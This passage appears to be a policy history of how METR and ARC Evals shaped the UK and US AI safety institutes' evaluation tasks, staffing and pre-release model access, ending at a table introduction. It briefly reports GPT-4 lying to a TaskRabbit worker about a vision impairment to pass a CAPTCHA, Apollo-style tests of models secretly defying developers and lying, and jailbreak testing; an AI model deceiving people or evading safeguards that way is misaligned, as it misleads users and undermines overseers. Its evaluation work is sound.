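The date when METR's tasks reached the UK institute is less clear. The institutes dated METR's private suite to 2023 and recorded viewing its public tasks on 4 October 2023, a month before the UK institute's launch. But the web address they gave contains the name METR, which the team adopted only that December. The year may be a mistake for 2024, or someone may have updated the address in an older note. The UK institute had the tasks by October 2024, when it used them. This is good evidence that METR shaped the institute's early testing, but it does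 not show that METR influenced its founding.

The US institute used none of METR's tasks in these tests. This is surprising because Christiano, who had founded ARC, was by then the institute's head of AI safety. The institute's software tests came from academics and measured how much an agent could improve a machine learning model, on a scale where the best human result was 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 57%. As one would expect of a small institute with little money for inventing methods, it borrowed from outsiders, but mostly from universities.

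HarmBench is a partial exception. Both institutes used its collection of harmful requests to test whether jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, would make Claude comply. Hendrycks, one of its twelve authors, runs the Center for AI Safety, so the US institute did use work from a group that safety donors had funded. But HarmBench appeared in 2024, after both institutes had been set up, and it tests a model's refusals rather than its autonomy.

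US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 in December with many of the same materials. The US institute again used Cybench, MLAgentBench and LAB-Bench, and the UK institute again ran 47 cyber challenges, 32 private and 15 public. The biggest change was the involvement of security specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which METR could not have called on in the same way. The specialists read transcripts of the US cyber tests and gave their opinions on how realistic the tasks were and where o1 was strong or weak.

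### What came from security and biology

Both institutes' cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges, which security professionals and students had used in competitions long before anyone tested language models with them. The organiser hides a "flag", usually a random string of characters, in a computer system, and a competitor must find and exploit weaknesses in the system to reach it. The format suits AI evaluations because a computer can check the answer and the organiser can make the route to the flag as long or difficult as needed.

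The UK institute's experts rated each challenge by the skill a person would need, from no cybersecurity skills up to the skills of a well-resourced nation state. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90% of the challenges at the level of a technically competent non-expert when it had ten attempts at each. It solved 36% at the level of an apprentice with one to three years' experience. This scale is about which kinds of attacker a model could help, which is arguably more useful to a security ministry than METR's measure of difficulty in hours.

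The UK institute's staff also repeated some failed challenges while giving the model hints or correcting it when it went off track, to find the least help it needed to succeed. On one difficult challenge, Claude consistently identified two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the most important one, even with hints. ARC Evals' overseers had also intervened in runs, but they tried to avoid helping with the task itself. The UK method therefore looks like a different idea, suited to the danger of a criminal working with a model.

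Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each challenge, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. In the US AISI and UK AISI tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of the four models solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team longer than 75 minutes. Security competitions gave researchers another way to measure difficulty in human time, independently of METR. The measure is imperfect because the competing teams differed in size and the fastest team is hardly typical.

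A cyber range, also borrowed from the security field, is a practice network of simulated machines on which security staff rehearse attacks and defences. An AI agent in a range has to move from machine to machine, as a real attacker would, whereas most of the 2024 challenges were single puzzles. The UK institute has since added ranges to its tests. Neither the idea of a range nor the skill needed to build one depended on ARC Evals.

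The institutes' biology tests drew even less on METR's work. The US institute used LAB-Bench because its questions concern practical laboratory work, such as finding out why an experiment failed, and because human experts' scores were available. Claude was significantly weaker than the experts on three of the five sets of questions. It was slightly better than them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools like theirs. The US institute recommended human uplift studies in a real laboratory, because multiple-choice questions give only a preliminary indication of danger.

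The UK institute withheld its biology results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the names of the people who wrote the tests. Governments have good reason to keep such tests secret, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker. They also employ specialists with access to classified information about weapons programmes, which no donor can buy for a nonprofit. RAND was one of the Taskforce's partners, but the institutes did not credit it with any of the tasks they published for Claude. It may still have contributed substantially to the biology tests without that being made public.

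### Inspect

The UK institute wrote its own evaluation software, Inspect. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced its open-source release in spring 2024. An evaluator uses Inspect to describe a task, give a model tools, run the model in a sealed environment and score the outcome. It does the same job as ARC Evals' scaffolding program, plus much of what ARC's human overseers had done by hand. A shared platform also makes it easier for one organisation to repeat another's test, because small differences in setup can change a score.

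Little evidence suggests that the UK institute copied Inspect from the nonprofits. Kinniment and colleagues had decided not to publish the code for their agents, and the basic agent loop was already public knowledge. ARC Evals could have shared its code privately, as METR later shared tasks, but no record shows that it did.

The US institute converted both Cybench and MLAgentBench to run on Inspect for its 2024 tests, so much of its published testing combined university tasks with British government software. METR, the best-known nonprofit in the field, later built its own platform on Inspect too, and now depends on a tool that a government paid for and gave away. One would expect roughly the reverse if the nonprofits had supplied the foundations and the institutes had merely built on them.

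METR's tasks and Inspect largely complement each other, however. Inspect is software for running tests, so it is of little use without good tasks, and METR's long tasks were slow and expensive to write and time. In 2024 the UK institute had a large technical budget and a growing team, but it still chose to adapt METR's tasks instead of replacing them all.

### Time horizons and tests for deception

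By 2026 the UK institute was also using time horizons. In May it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which applies the measure to cyber tasks and gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. Given that reference to METR, the institute's choice of the same measure is unlikely to be a coincidence. It was also a change in how the institute reported results, since its cyber experts had rated challenges by skill in 2024.

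The institute has also used the measure outside cybersecurity. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites the institute's estimate of 30 minutes for GPT-6 Astra on mathematics. The post's own estimate, over a wider set of tasks, is probably 15 to 40 minutes. "No-CoT" means the model must answer without first writing out its reasoning, so these figures are not comparable with METR's main series.

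Time horizons are thus a later case of government adopting a nonprofit's method. An institute that reports them faces the same difficulties as METR. It has to find or write ever longer tasks and pay skilled people to time them, and METR has already run out of tasks that are long enough.

The evidence that the institutes adopted methods from Apollo Research is weaker. In a typical Apollo test, the tester gives a model a goal and lets it discover while working that the goal conflicts with what its developers want. The tester then watches whether the model secretly acts against their wishes and whether it lies about this when questioned. Such a test examines what a model tends to do, whereas ARC Evals had measured what models were able to do, deliberately overriding their inclinations.

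Apollo and the institutes all tested o1 in 2024. OpenAI (2024) mentioned the institutes' tests in its safety report on the model but did not include them. The institutes' published tests of o1 covered cyber, biology and software. Neither these nor their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet included anything comparable to Apollo's work on deception. The UK institute and Apollo later both took part in testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they could have exchanged methods. This joint work doesn't show that the institute adopted Apollo's tests, since it could equally have developed its own.

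### Scaling policies

ARC Evals' most influential idea may have been a plan for acting on test results, which it called a responsible scaling policy. The team developed it from the conditional promise in Barnes's job advertisement. Under such a policy, a company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protections it must have in place before it continues. Anthropic published the first such company policy in September 2023.

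The British government took up the idea within weeks. In October 2023, just before its AI summit, it published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which recommended "responsible capability scaling" to developers, among other practices. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, co-hosted by Britain and South Korea. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate protections, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

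The order of events and the similar wording both fit the claim that ARC Evals influenced the government. But Anthropic's policy was public by then, and British officials were in regular contact with the companies. They could have taken the idea from Anthropic, in which case ARC Evals influenced them only indirectly. Other people also had similar ideas. Kinniment and colleagues described their own pilot as a step towards the tests for dangerous abilities that Toby Shevlane and others had proposed in May 2023.

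A scaling policy, though not itself a test, gives test results consequences. Once a company has promised to add protections when a model reaches a certain level of ability, someone has to measure that ability, and the company has a reason to care whether the measurement is right. Kwa and colleagues cited such promises as one reason for wanting better measurements. By helping to spread these promises, ARC Evals probably increased the demand for its kind of work, whether a nonprofit or a government did it.

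### Where each method came from

Some of these borrowings are directly credited, but the only evidence for others is a resemblance and a plausible sequence of dates.

| Method | Origin | Adopter | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long software and machine learning tasks | METR | UK institute, by October 2024 | Strong: the institute credited METR, and most of the tasks were private |
| Human completion times for those tasks | METR | UK institute, by October 2024 | Strong: the institute credited METR |
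| Organisation of tasks into families | METR | UK institute | Weak: the same term, but no credit for the format |
| Loop that lets a model use tools | Published research, including ReAct | ARC Evals and both institutes | Strong, and it counts against a debt to ARC Evals |
| Time horizon | METR, after a proposal by Ngo and similar ideas from Carlsmith and Cotra | UK institute, by May 2026 | Strong for later use, but too late for the founding |
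| HarmBench | Researchers including the head of the Center for AI Safety | Both institutes, in 2024 | Strong for use, but too late for the founding |
| Tests for deception | Apollo Research | Possibly the UK institute | Weak: they tested the same model, with no sign of adoption |
| Scaling policies | ARC Evals, with Anthropic as the first company to publish one | UK guidance in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024 | Moderate: the content and dates fit, but the idea may have come through Anthropic |
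| Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges | The security field | UK institute for both, US institute for the challenges | Strong, and independent of METR |
| Biology questions | FutureHouse | US institute, in 2024 | Strong for the US; the UK has not named its authors |
| Inspect | UK institute | US institute and METR | Strong, with the influence running from government to nonprofit |

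## Staff: who moved from funded nonprofits into government

The UK institute could copy METR's tasks, but it also needed people who knew how to run such tests, and in 2023 there were very few. Some of the early staff came from nonprofits backed by AI safety donors, but most of the leaders came from companies, universities and the civil service. Christiano was the only prominent recruit from ARC.

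### The UK's first team

In June 2023, Hogarth found only one frontier AI researcher in the department, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field. Rajkumar had paused his doctorate that April after the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, recruited him. By September, the Frontier AI Taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of such experience between them, though the Taskforce did not say how many researchers it had.

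The researchers had experience at Microsoft, DeepMind and three AI safety groups: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Safety donors had funded Redwood and the Center for AI Safety, and so had helped to train some of the first people to test AI models for the British government. The Taskforce did not break the team down by employer, so it is unclear how many researchers came from these two groups or how senior they were.

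The Taskforce listed no recruits from ARC Evals. It named ARC Evals first among its partners, so it would have had good reason to mention anyone it had hired from there. Britain therefore most likely began its work without hiring anyone who had tested GPT-4 and Claude with Barnes.

The senior researchers came from universities. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on deep learning and alignment, helped plan the research programme before the November summit.

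Ilott, the director, came from Downing Street, where he had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office. Before that he had led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Hogarth praised his ability to recruit and shape teams. The Taskforce probably needed his knowledge of Whitehall to hire researchers so quickly, and an AI nonprofit could not have supplied someone with that knowledge.

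Christiano was one of the seven initial members of the Taskforce's expert advisory board. Three others came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The remaining three were the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, a senior doctor, and Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping to prepare the summit.

### Partners and secondments

The Taskforce also planned to work with outsiders who kept their own jobs. It planned to work closely with ARC Evals before the summit to assess risks "just beyond the frontier", and to work with Redwood and with Jeff Alstott, Christopher Mouton and their team at RAND. Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety were to help it reach other scientists. At Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf led the work on cybersecurity. She had previously led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, at OpenAI, so her experience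 of testing models came from a company.

The Taskforce announced secondments from only one partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops new ways to govern technology. Its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, joined to help develop social evaluations of frontier models, which are very different from ARC's tests of autonomy.

By October 2024 the UK institute had METR's private tasks, which it got through either the 2023 partnership or later contact with the same team. METR's staff may also have shown the government's researchers how to set up the tasks and interpret failures. A published report would show little of that kind of help, so it is easy to exaggerate or overlook.

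### The careers of the leaders

Jade Leung joined the Taskforce in October 2023, just before it became an institute. By May 2024 she was the institute's chief technology officer, and its technical team had grown to more than 30 researchers, according to UK AISI. Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) reports that she worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, partly as its governance lead. Since August 2025 she has split her time between the institute and Downing Street, where she advises the Prime Minister on AI.

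Before OpenAI, Leung helped to found and lead GovAI, a research group on AI policy, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI's page *Jade Leung* lists among her publications *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, the 2023 paper in which Shevlane and others proposed tests for dangerous abilities. Leung had therefore helped to make the case for such tests before she entered government. GovAI depends on donors, so safety philanthropy deserves some credit for her early career, but the institute hired her from OpenAI.

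Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist, came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Chris Summerfield, a research director, came from Google DeepMind and Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer. He has held government posts since 2007, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

The table sorts these careers by type of employer. It also includes the five people the US Commerce Department appointed to its institute on 16 April 2024, whose careers NIST described.

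| Person and role | Nonprofit | Company | University | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth, UK chair | | Technology investor | | |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's first frontier AI researcher | | | Doctoral student | |
| Ollie Ilott, UK director | | | | Downing Street, Cabinet Office |
| Yarin Gal, UK research director | | | Oxford | |
| David Krueger, helped plan UK research | | | Cambridge | |
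| Jade Leung, UK chief technology officer | GovAI, then at Oxford | OpenAI | | |
| Geoffrey Irving, UK chief scientist | | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | | |
| Chris Summerfield, UK research director | | Google DeepMind | Oxford | |
| Adam Beaumont, UK interim director | | | | GCHQ |
| Paul Christiano, US head of AI safety | ARC | OpenAI | | |
| Mara Campbell, US acting chief operating officer | | | | Economic Development Administration |
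| Adam Russell, US chief vision officer | | | Southern California, Maryland | Two defence and intelligence research agencies |
| Rob Reich, US senior adviser | | | Stanford | |
| Mark Latonero, US head of international engagement | Partnership on AI | | | White House, NIST |

Six of the fourteen had worked or studied at universities immediately before or alongside their new roles, five had worked for companies, and five had worked in government. Only three, Latonero, Leung and Christiano, had worked for nonprofits. Technology companies created Latonero's nonprofit, the Partnership on AI. Of the other two, only Christiano had been involved in testing models at a nonprofit.

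This count covers only prominent people, but evaluation also depends on the engineers who write and run the tests. The AI Security Institute says its technical staff, now more than 100, have experience from industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories, though it doesn't give the proportions. Nonprofits may have supplied a much larger share of the engineers than of the leaders.

### Paul Christiano

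Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. He then founded ARC. He joined the UK advisory board in September 2023, and seven months later the US institute made him head of AI safety.

His new job was to design and conduct tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that matter to national security, and to advise on how to run tests and reduce risks. When NIST announced the appointment, it cited among his qualifications the donor-funded evaluation project he had launched, which became METR. The US government had put him in charge of similar work, and no other documented staff move fits the claim as well.

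Christiano joined the US institute five months after its founding, so his move could have affected its early work but not the decision to create it. The visible effect on that work is small, since the institute used none of METR's tasks in its published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He may still have influenced which tests the institute chose, whom it hired or what it told officials and companies in private.

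He stayed on under the Trump administration, and by September 2026 he was a senior technical adviser at the US centre. That month he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. He sits on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but said these numbers were subjective and did not come from a precise model. His main worry was that AI systems might soon do AI research without human help, which could speed up progress so much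 that no one could make the systems safe in time. He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the danger if it acted well.

Christiano remains an adviser to the US centre, but has recused himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Evaluations are the work the institute hired him to do, so his role as an adviser is poor evidence that ARC's experience still informs the centre's tests.

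### Training programmes and fellowships

Donors also paid to train people before they joined any evaluation group. MATS, an independent fellowship, pairs researchers with AI safety mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. The Cognitive Revolution podcast's host says in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that he supported MATS as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Fellows now get $1,250 a week and access to $2,000 a week of computing, a total of $39,000 over the 12 weeks, not counting housing and meals.

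According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part in its programme since late 2021. MATS names two dozen organisations that have hired its alumni, and the UK institute is the only government body among them. Joseph Bloom, the institute's head of model transparency, is an alumnus. So is Jay Bailey, who trained in evaluation while working at the institute and has since moved to Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit.

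MATS also supplied people to the nonprofits that worked with the institutes. One participant later worked as a contractor for METR, testing GPT-4 before the model's release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Some of the donors' influence on the institutes may therefore have come through the MATS training programme and then through an evaluation group.

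No published count shows how many MATS alumni went to either institute. The closest evidence is a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, in which MATS asked about government employment but published results by cohort only for AI safety organisations and frontier laboratories. Alumni with successful careers were also more likely to respond. The published figures are inconsistent too, with the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations given as 50% to 80% or more in the summary but 83% to 100% in the results for individual cohorts.

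How much MATS added to the UK institute's staff depends on the missing number. If just 2% of MATS participants had joined, that would be about 13 people, or roughly an eighth of a technical staff of 100. If only Bloom and Bailey joined, MATS would hardly have affected the size of the team.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is the closest American equivalent, though it trains people for policy work rather than research. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that it places fellows with technical knowledge, mostly of AI and biotechnology, in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks for one or two years. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

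Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that Horizon has placed more than 50 fellows, some at the Commerce Department. More than 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Neither source mentions a fellow working at the US institute, and the Commerce Department also runs the census and the weather service, so the fellows there may have worked in other parts of the department. Leung, who had been at GovAI, later joined the UK institute, but one case does not show how many others did.

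### The charge that donors gained influence through staff

Critics see a problem in many of the same careers. Donors who feared that AI would cause a catastrophe had paid for research groups and fellowships that trained people who shared that fear, and these people were now telling governments which dangers to test for. Even without bribes or instructions, a government that hired the best-qualified person would tend to adopt the donors' priorities if donors had paid to train most of the available experts. It might then give less attention to bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing.

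In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. According to a summary of the report in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. This was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Lazzaro argued that the arrangement allowed Silicon Valley to influence officials from the inside.

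Politico also reported on the influence of Silicon Valley "doomers" on Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's plans for AI. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), which cited that story, linked several of the Taskforce's members to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good and has supplied much of the money for work on catastrophic AI risk. According to the article, Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. He was working at OpenAI and sharing a home with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising ARC.

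Byline Times left out a more direct conflict of interest than an old friendship or a grant to a former employer. The Taskforce announced Christiano's place on its advisory board and its partnership with ARC Evals in the same report, when ARC Evals was still part of the nonprofit he had founded.

The same article also reports that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founders of DeepMind, had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, and that Bengio's research institute had received $10 million from Google in three grants. If such ties shape advice, the Taskforce was open to influence from AI companies as well as from philanthropists who worried about those companies, and the two groups sometimes want different things.

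The sharpest reaction came in the United States, where VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism, and with longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process without telling staff. Members of both parties in Congress had already criticized NIST for considering a research grant to RAND without announcing a competition for such grants.

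### How well the charge holds up

VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. Its wording would fit two unhappy employees as well as fifty, but two would be too few to call a revolt. The anonymity doesn't make the story false, because employees afraid of losing their jobs would have good reason to hide where they worked. The story is fairly good evidence that some people objected, but weak evidence that many did.

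Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the tasks that President Biden's executive order had given the institute. These included testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Christiano's doctorate is in computer science, so he was qualified by his experience with AI models and their evaluation rather than by knowledge of weapons. The institute needed this experience to test models, and few people outside the AI companies had it. Kaushik also understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive. They were used to careful measurement, and the government was asking them to help evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models.

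The executive order is also a partial answer to the charge, because Christiano did not choose the subjects it assigned to the institute. Critics can reply that donors influenced the order itself. An opinion piece in The Daily Beast argued that RAND heavily shaped the order after taking $25 million from Open Philanthropy. If that is right, donors had more influence through policy advice before the institute existed than through its staff.

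The institute's published work is better evidence of Christiano's influence than his friendships are. If the institute had set its agenda around his fear of losing control of AI, it would probably have tested whether models could replicate themselves or escape supervision. None of the tests it published in 2024 covered either, although it may have run others in private. On this evidence, the staff who worried about its objectivity had little reason to complain about what it measured.

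Only a few documented recruits came from donor-funded groups, which weakens both the claim that the nonprofits built the institutes and the charge that donors captured them. The more the nonprofits' people shaped government testing, the more seriously one has to take that charge, so it is awkward to defend both the nonprofits' importance and the institutes' independence.

Britain's main formal protection was its conflict-of-interest rules. The Frontier AI Taskforce said that all its appointments would comply with the department's normal policy, and that appointees who left would be subject to the standard business appointment rules, which cover jobs taken after government. Former ministers face similar rules, and in 2025 Sunak had to seek advice under them before becoming a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, according to ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025).

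Rules about later jobs do little to address the critics' main concern, the ties and beliefs that people brought with them. The department's conflict policy could cover Christiano's link to ARC Evals or any shares he held in OpenAI. The department did not respond when Byline Times asked how the policy worked in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, though it could easily have published the answers. Beliefs are harder to regulate, because an adviser who steps aside from a decision about his own organisation still brings his opinion about which risks matter most to other decisions. The practical safeguard is to have advisers who disagree, and the Taskforce's board at least brought in people with other priorities, including its intelligence officials and its doctor.

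## Access to unreleased models: from ARC's arrangements to government agreements

An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer allows it. ARC's team got this permission from OpenAI and Anthropic before any government did. The British and American governments later negotiated their own access with those two companies and others.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave ARC

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report released with the model. That month, the company began recruiting outside experts to look for dangers, eventually using more than 50 in fields ranging from chemistry to disinformation. OpenAI gave ARC's team, which was part of this effort, several early versions of GPT-4 to test whether the model could replicate itself and acquire resources.

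ARC could not fine-tune these versions (train them further to do better at a particular kind of task). It also had no access to the version OpenAI was about to release, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in these areas had limited the versions ARC tested. It wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge whether GPT-4 had the abilities ARC was testing for. OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for either. ARC's team later ran its twelve tasks on the publicly released model.

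One advantage of early versions for testers is that they have fewer safeguards. OpenAI gave its outside experts as a group a version with minimal protections, but it did not specify which versions ARC received or how long ARC had them. ARC's access can't have lasted much more than seven months, because OpenAI was testing the launch version itself by 10 March 2023.

Much less is public about ARC's work on Anthropic's Claude, though non-disclosure agreements covered its work on both models. METR says that the companies did not formally commit to considering ARC's findings when deciding whether to release a model, and that ARC lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

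OpenAI could publish whatever it liked about the tests, and it chose to include an unflattering episode. GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs, so it contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. ARC could not have published this story without OpenAI's consent.

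OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company is committed to independent auditing and refers readers to the system card for its first steps. METR did not count the pilots as audits. It wanted formal arrangements committing companies to give outside evaluators access before releasing a new model and before training a larger one. When it wrote its account of the pilots, it had no such arrangements with any company, so ARC had no standing right of access to pass on to a government.

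### Britain's promise of early access

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree to let a government team test their latest models before release. No other country had reached such an agreement with the leading companies.

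The public version of the promise was vaguer. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) announced on 12 June that the three companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". A company could arguably have kept this promise by giving the government priority access to a model already on sale. Sunak did not name any models or dates, or say what would happen if the government found a danger.

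Officials were still working out what the promise covered. They first asked for the models' weights, which would have let them examine a model more deeply than by exchanging text with it. With the weights on a secure enough government computer, they could also have asked the model about nuclear secrets or biological weapons without revealing classified information to a company.

The companies refused to hand over their weights. They had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft, and giving them to one government would have made it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. British officials then realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. TIME reports that they preferred to stay on good terms with the companies rather than press for more access and risk losing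 what they had.

Testing on a company's computers raised another problem, because a company whose employees could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them without fixing the unsafe behaviour. The two sides agreed that the companies would not keep logs of the government's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and that the testers would not enter classified information. Testers could instead ask for help with a harmless virus, on the theory that a model able to give detailed advice about that could do the same for a dangerous one.

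In a September 2023 report, the Frontier AI Taskforce still described what the companies had promised as "deep model access", and it was arranging computing power for fine-tuning and for research into models' internal workings. It attributed this access to the Prime Minister's announcement. Elsewhere in the report, it mentioned that ARC Evals had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release, but did not credit ARC Evals with any part in the deal.

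### The Bletchley summit and the slow start of 2024

On 2 November 2023, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met ten AI companies at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on the session, records a shared ambition to work together on testing the next generation of models. Governments recognised their growing role in making sure outsiders tested frontier models before and after release. They accepted this role mainly for models developed in their own countries, which gave the most work to the United States, where most of the companies were based. No company explicitly promised in the statement to hand over a model.

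Three months later, the companies wanted the UK institute to speed up its tests and to explain how long they would take and what would happen if it found a fault, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Gale (2024) in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*. The government told the newspaper that it would share its findings with developers and expect them to act on any risks before launch, according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. The government had no power to enforce this expectation.

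About half a year after the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British group that researches how data and AI affect society, wrote in *Safety first?* that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to pre-release access. It cited press reports that three of the four had not yet provided what the UK AI Safety Institute had asked for. These reports suggest that companies caused delays by withholding their models, whereas the companies complained that testing was too slow, which presumably means they had let the testers in. Both could have been true of different companies, and vague terms would have made either problem worse.

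Access improved during 2024. By January 2025 the UK institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. TIME's sources said the Gemini test found no significant new risks. The institute still had no statutory powers. According to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024), it attributed the companies' cooperation to its being "world leading" and hoped the promised legislation would make it easier to work with more of them.

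The institute's reputation seems to have helped later. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, in 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, and the UK institute was the only non-American body it allowed to assess the danger. Within a week the institute published an evaluation warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. In 2023 ARC would have needed the company's agreement to publish such a warning.

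### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic nine months after its founding. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) dates the announcement to 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for giving the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also work together on research into how to evaluate models and reduce their risks.

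*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. They were still more formal than anything ARC had. They covered both current and future models, so they were close to the kind of standing arrangement METR wanted.

Christiano was head of AI safety at the institute by then. He had seen what ARC could and couldn't do with the access it got, and may well have used that knowledge in the negotiations. Neither NIST's announcement nor the press reports link him to the terms, so his influence on them is only a reasonable guess.

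The companies also had their own reasons to sign. Bloomberg Government noted that the agreements came during a growing push to regulate AI's most serious risks, including a controversial bill in California. A company that wanted to avoid binding rules could cite a voluntary agreement as evidence that such rules were unnecessary.

The two institutes agreed to share access to models as well as test results, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. One institute's good relations with a developer could therefore help the other. ARC and the governments announced no such arrangement.

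The Trump administration later renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit its AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's instructions to the US centre. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The three companies agreed to tests before release, further assessments afterwards and joint research. A spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", as the news site Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

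NIST disclosed more about how the tests worked than it had in 2024. Developers often supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards, which let testers measure what a model could do without having to get around its refusals. Evaluators from across the government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased and others done after a model's release.

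Anthropic kept its testing agreement with the US government during a dispute between them. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Two lawsuits were still unresolved in May. The agreement's survival suggests that both sides valued it. But it remained voluntary, and the centre had no permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed any of the bills to establish it in law.

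### How the terms compare

The table compares the arrangements as participants and the press have described them. "Not stated" means the published descriptions cited above leave the point unclear. The agreements themselves may be more specific.

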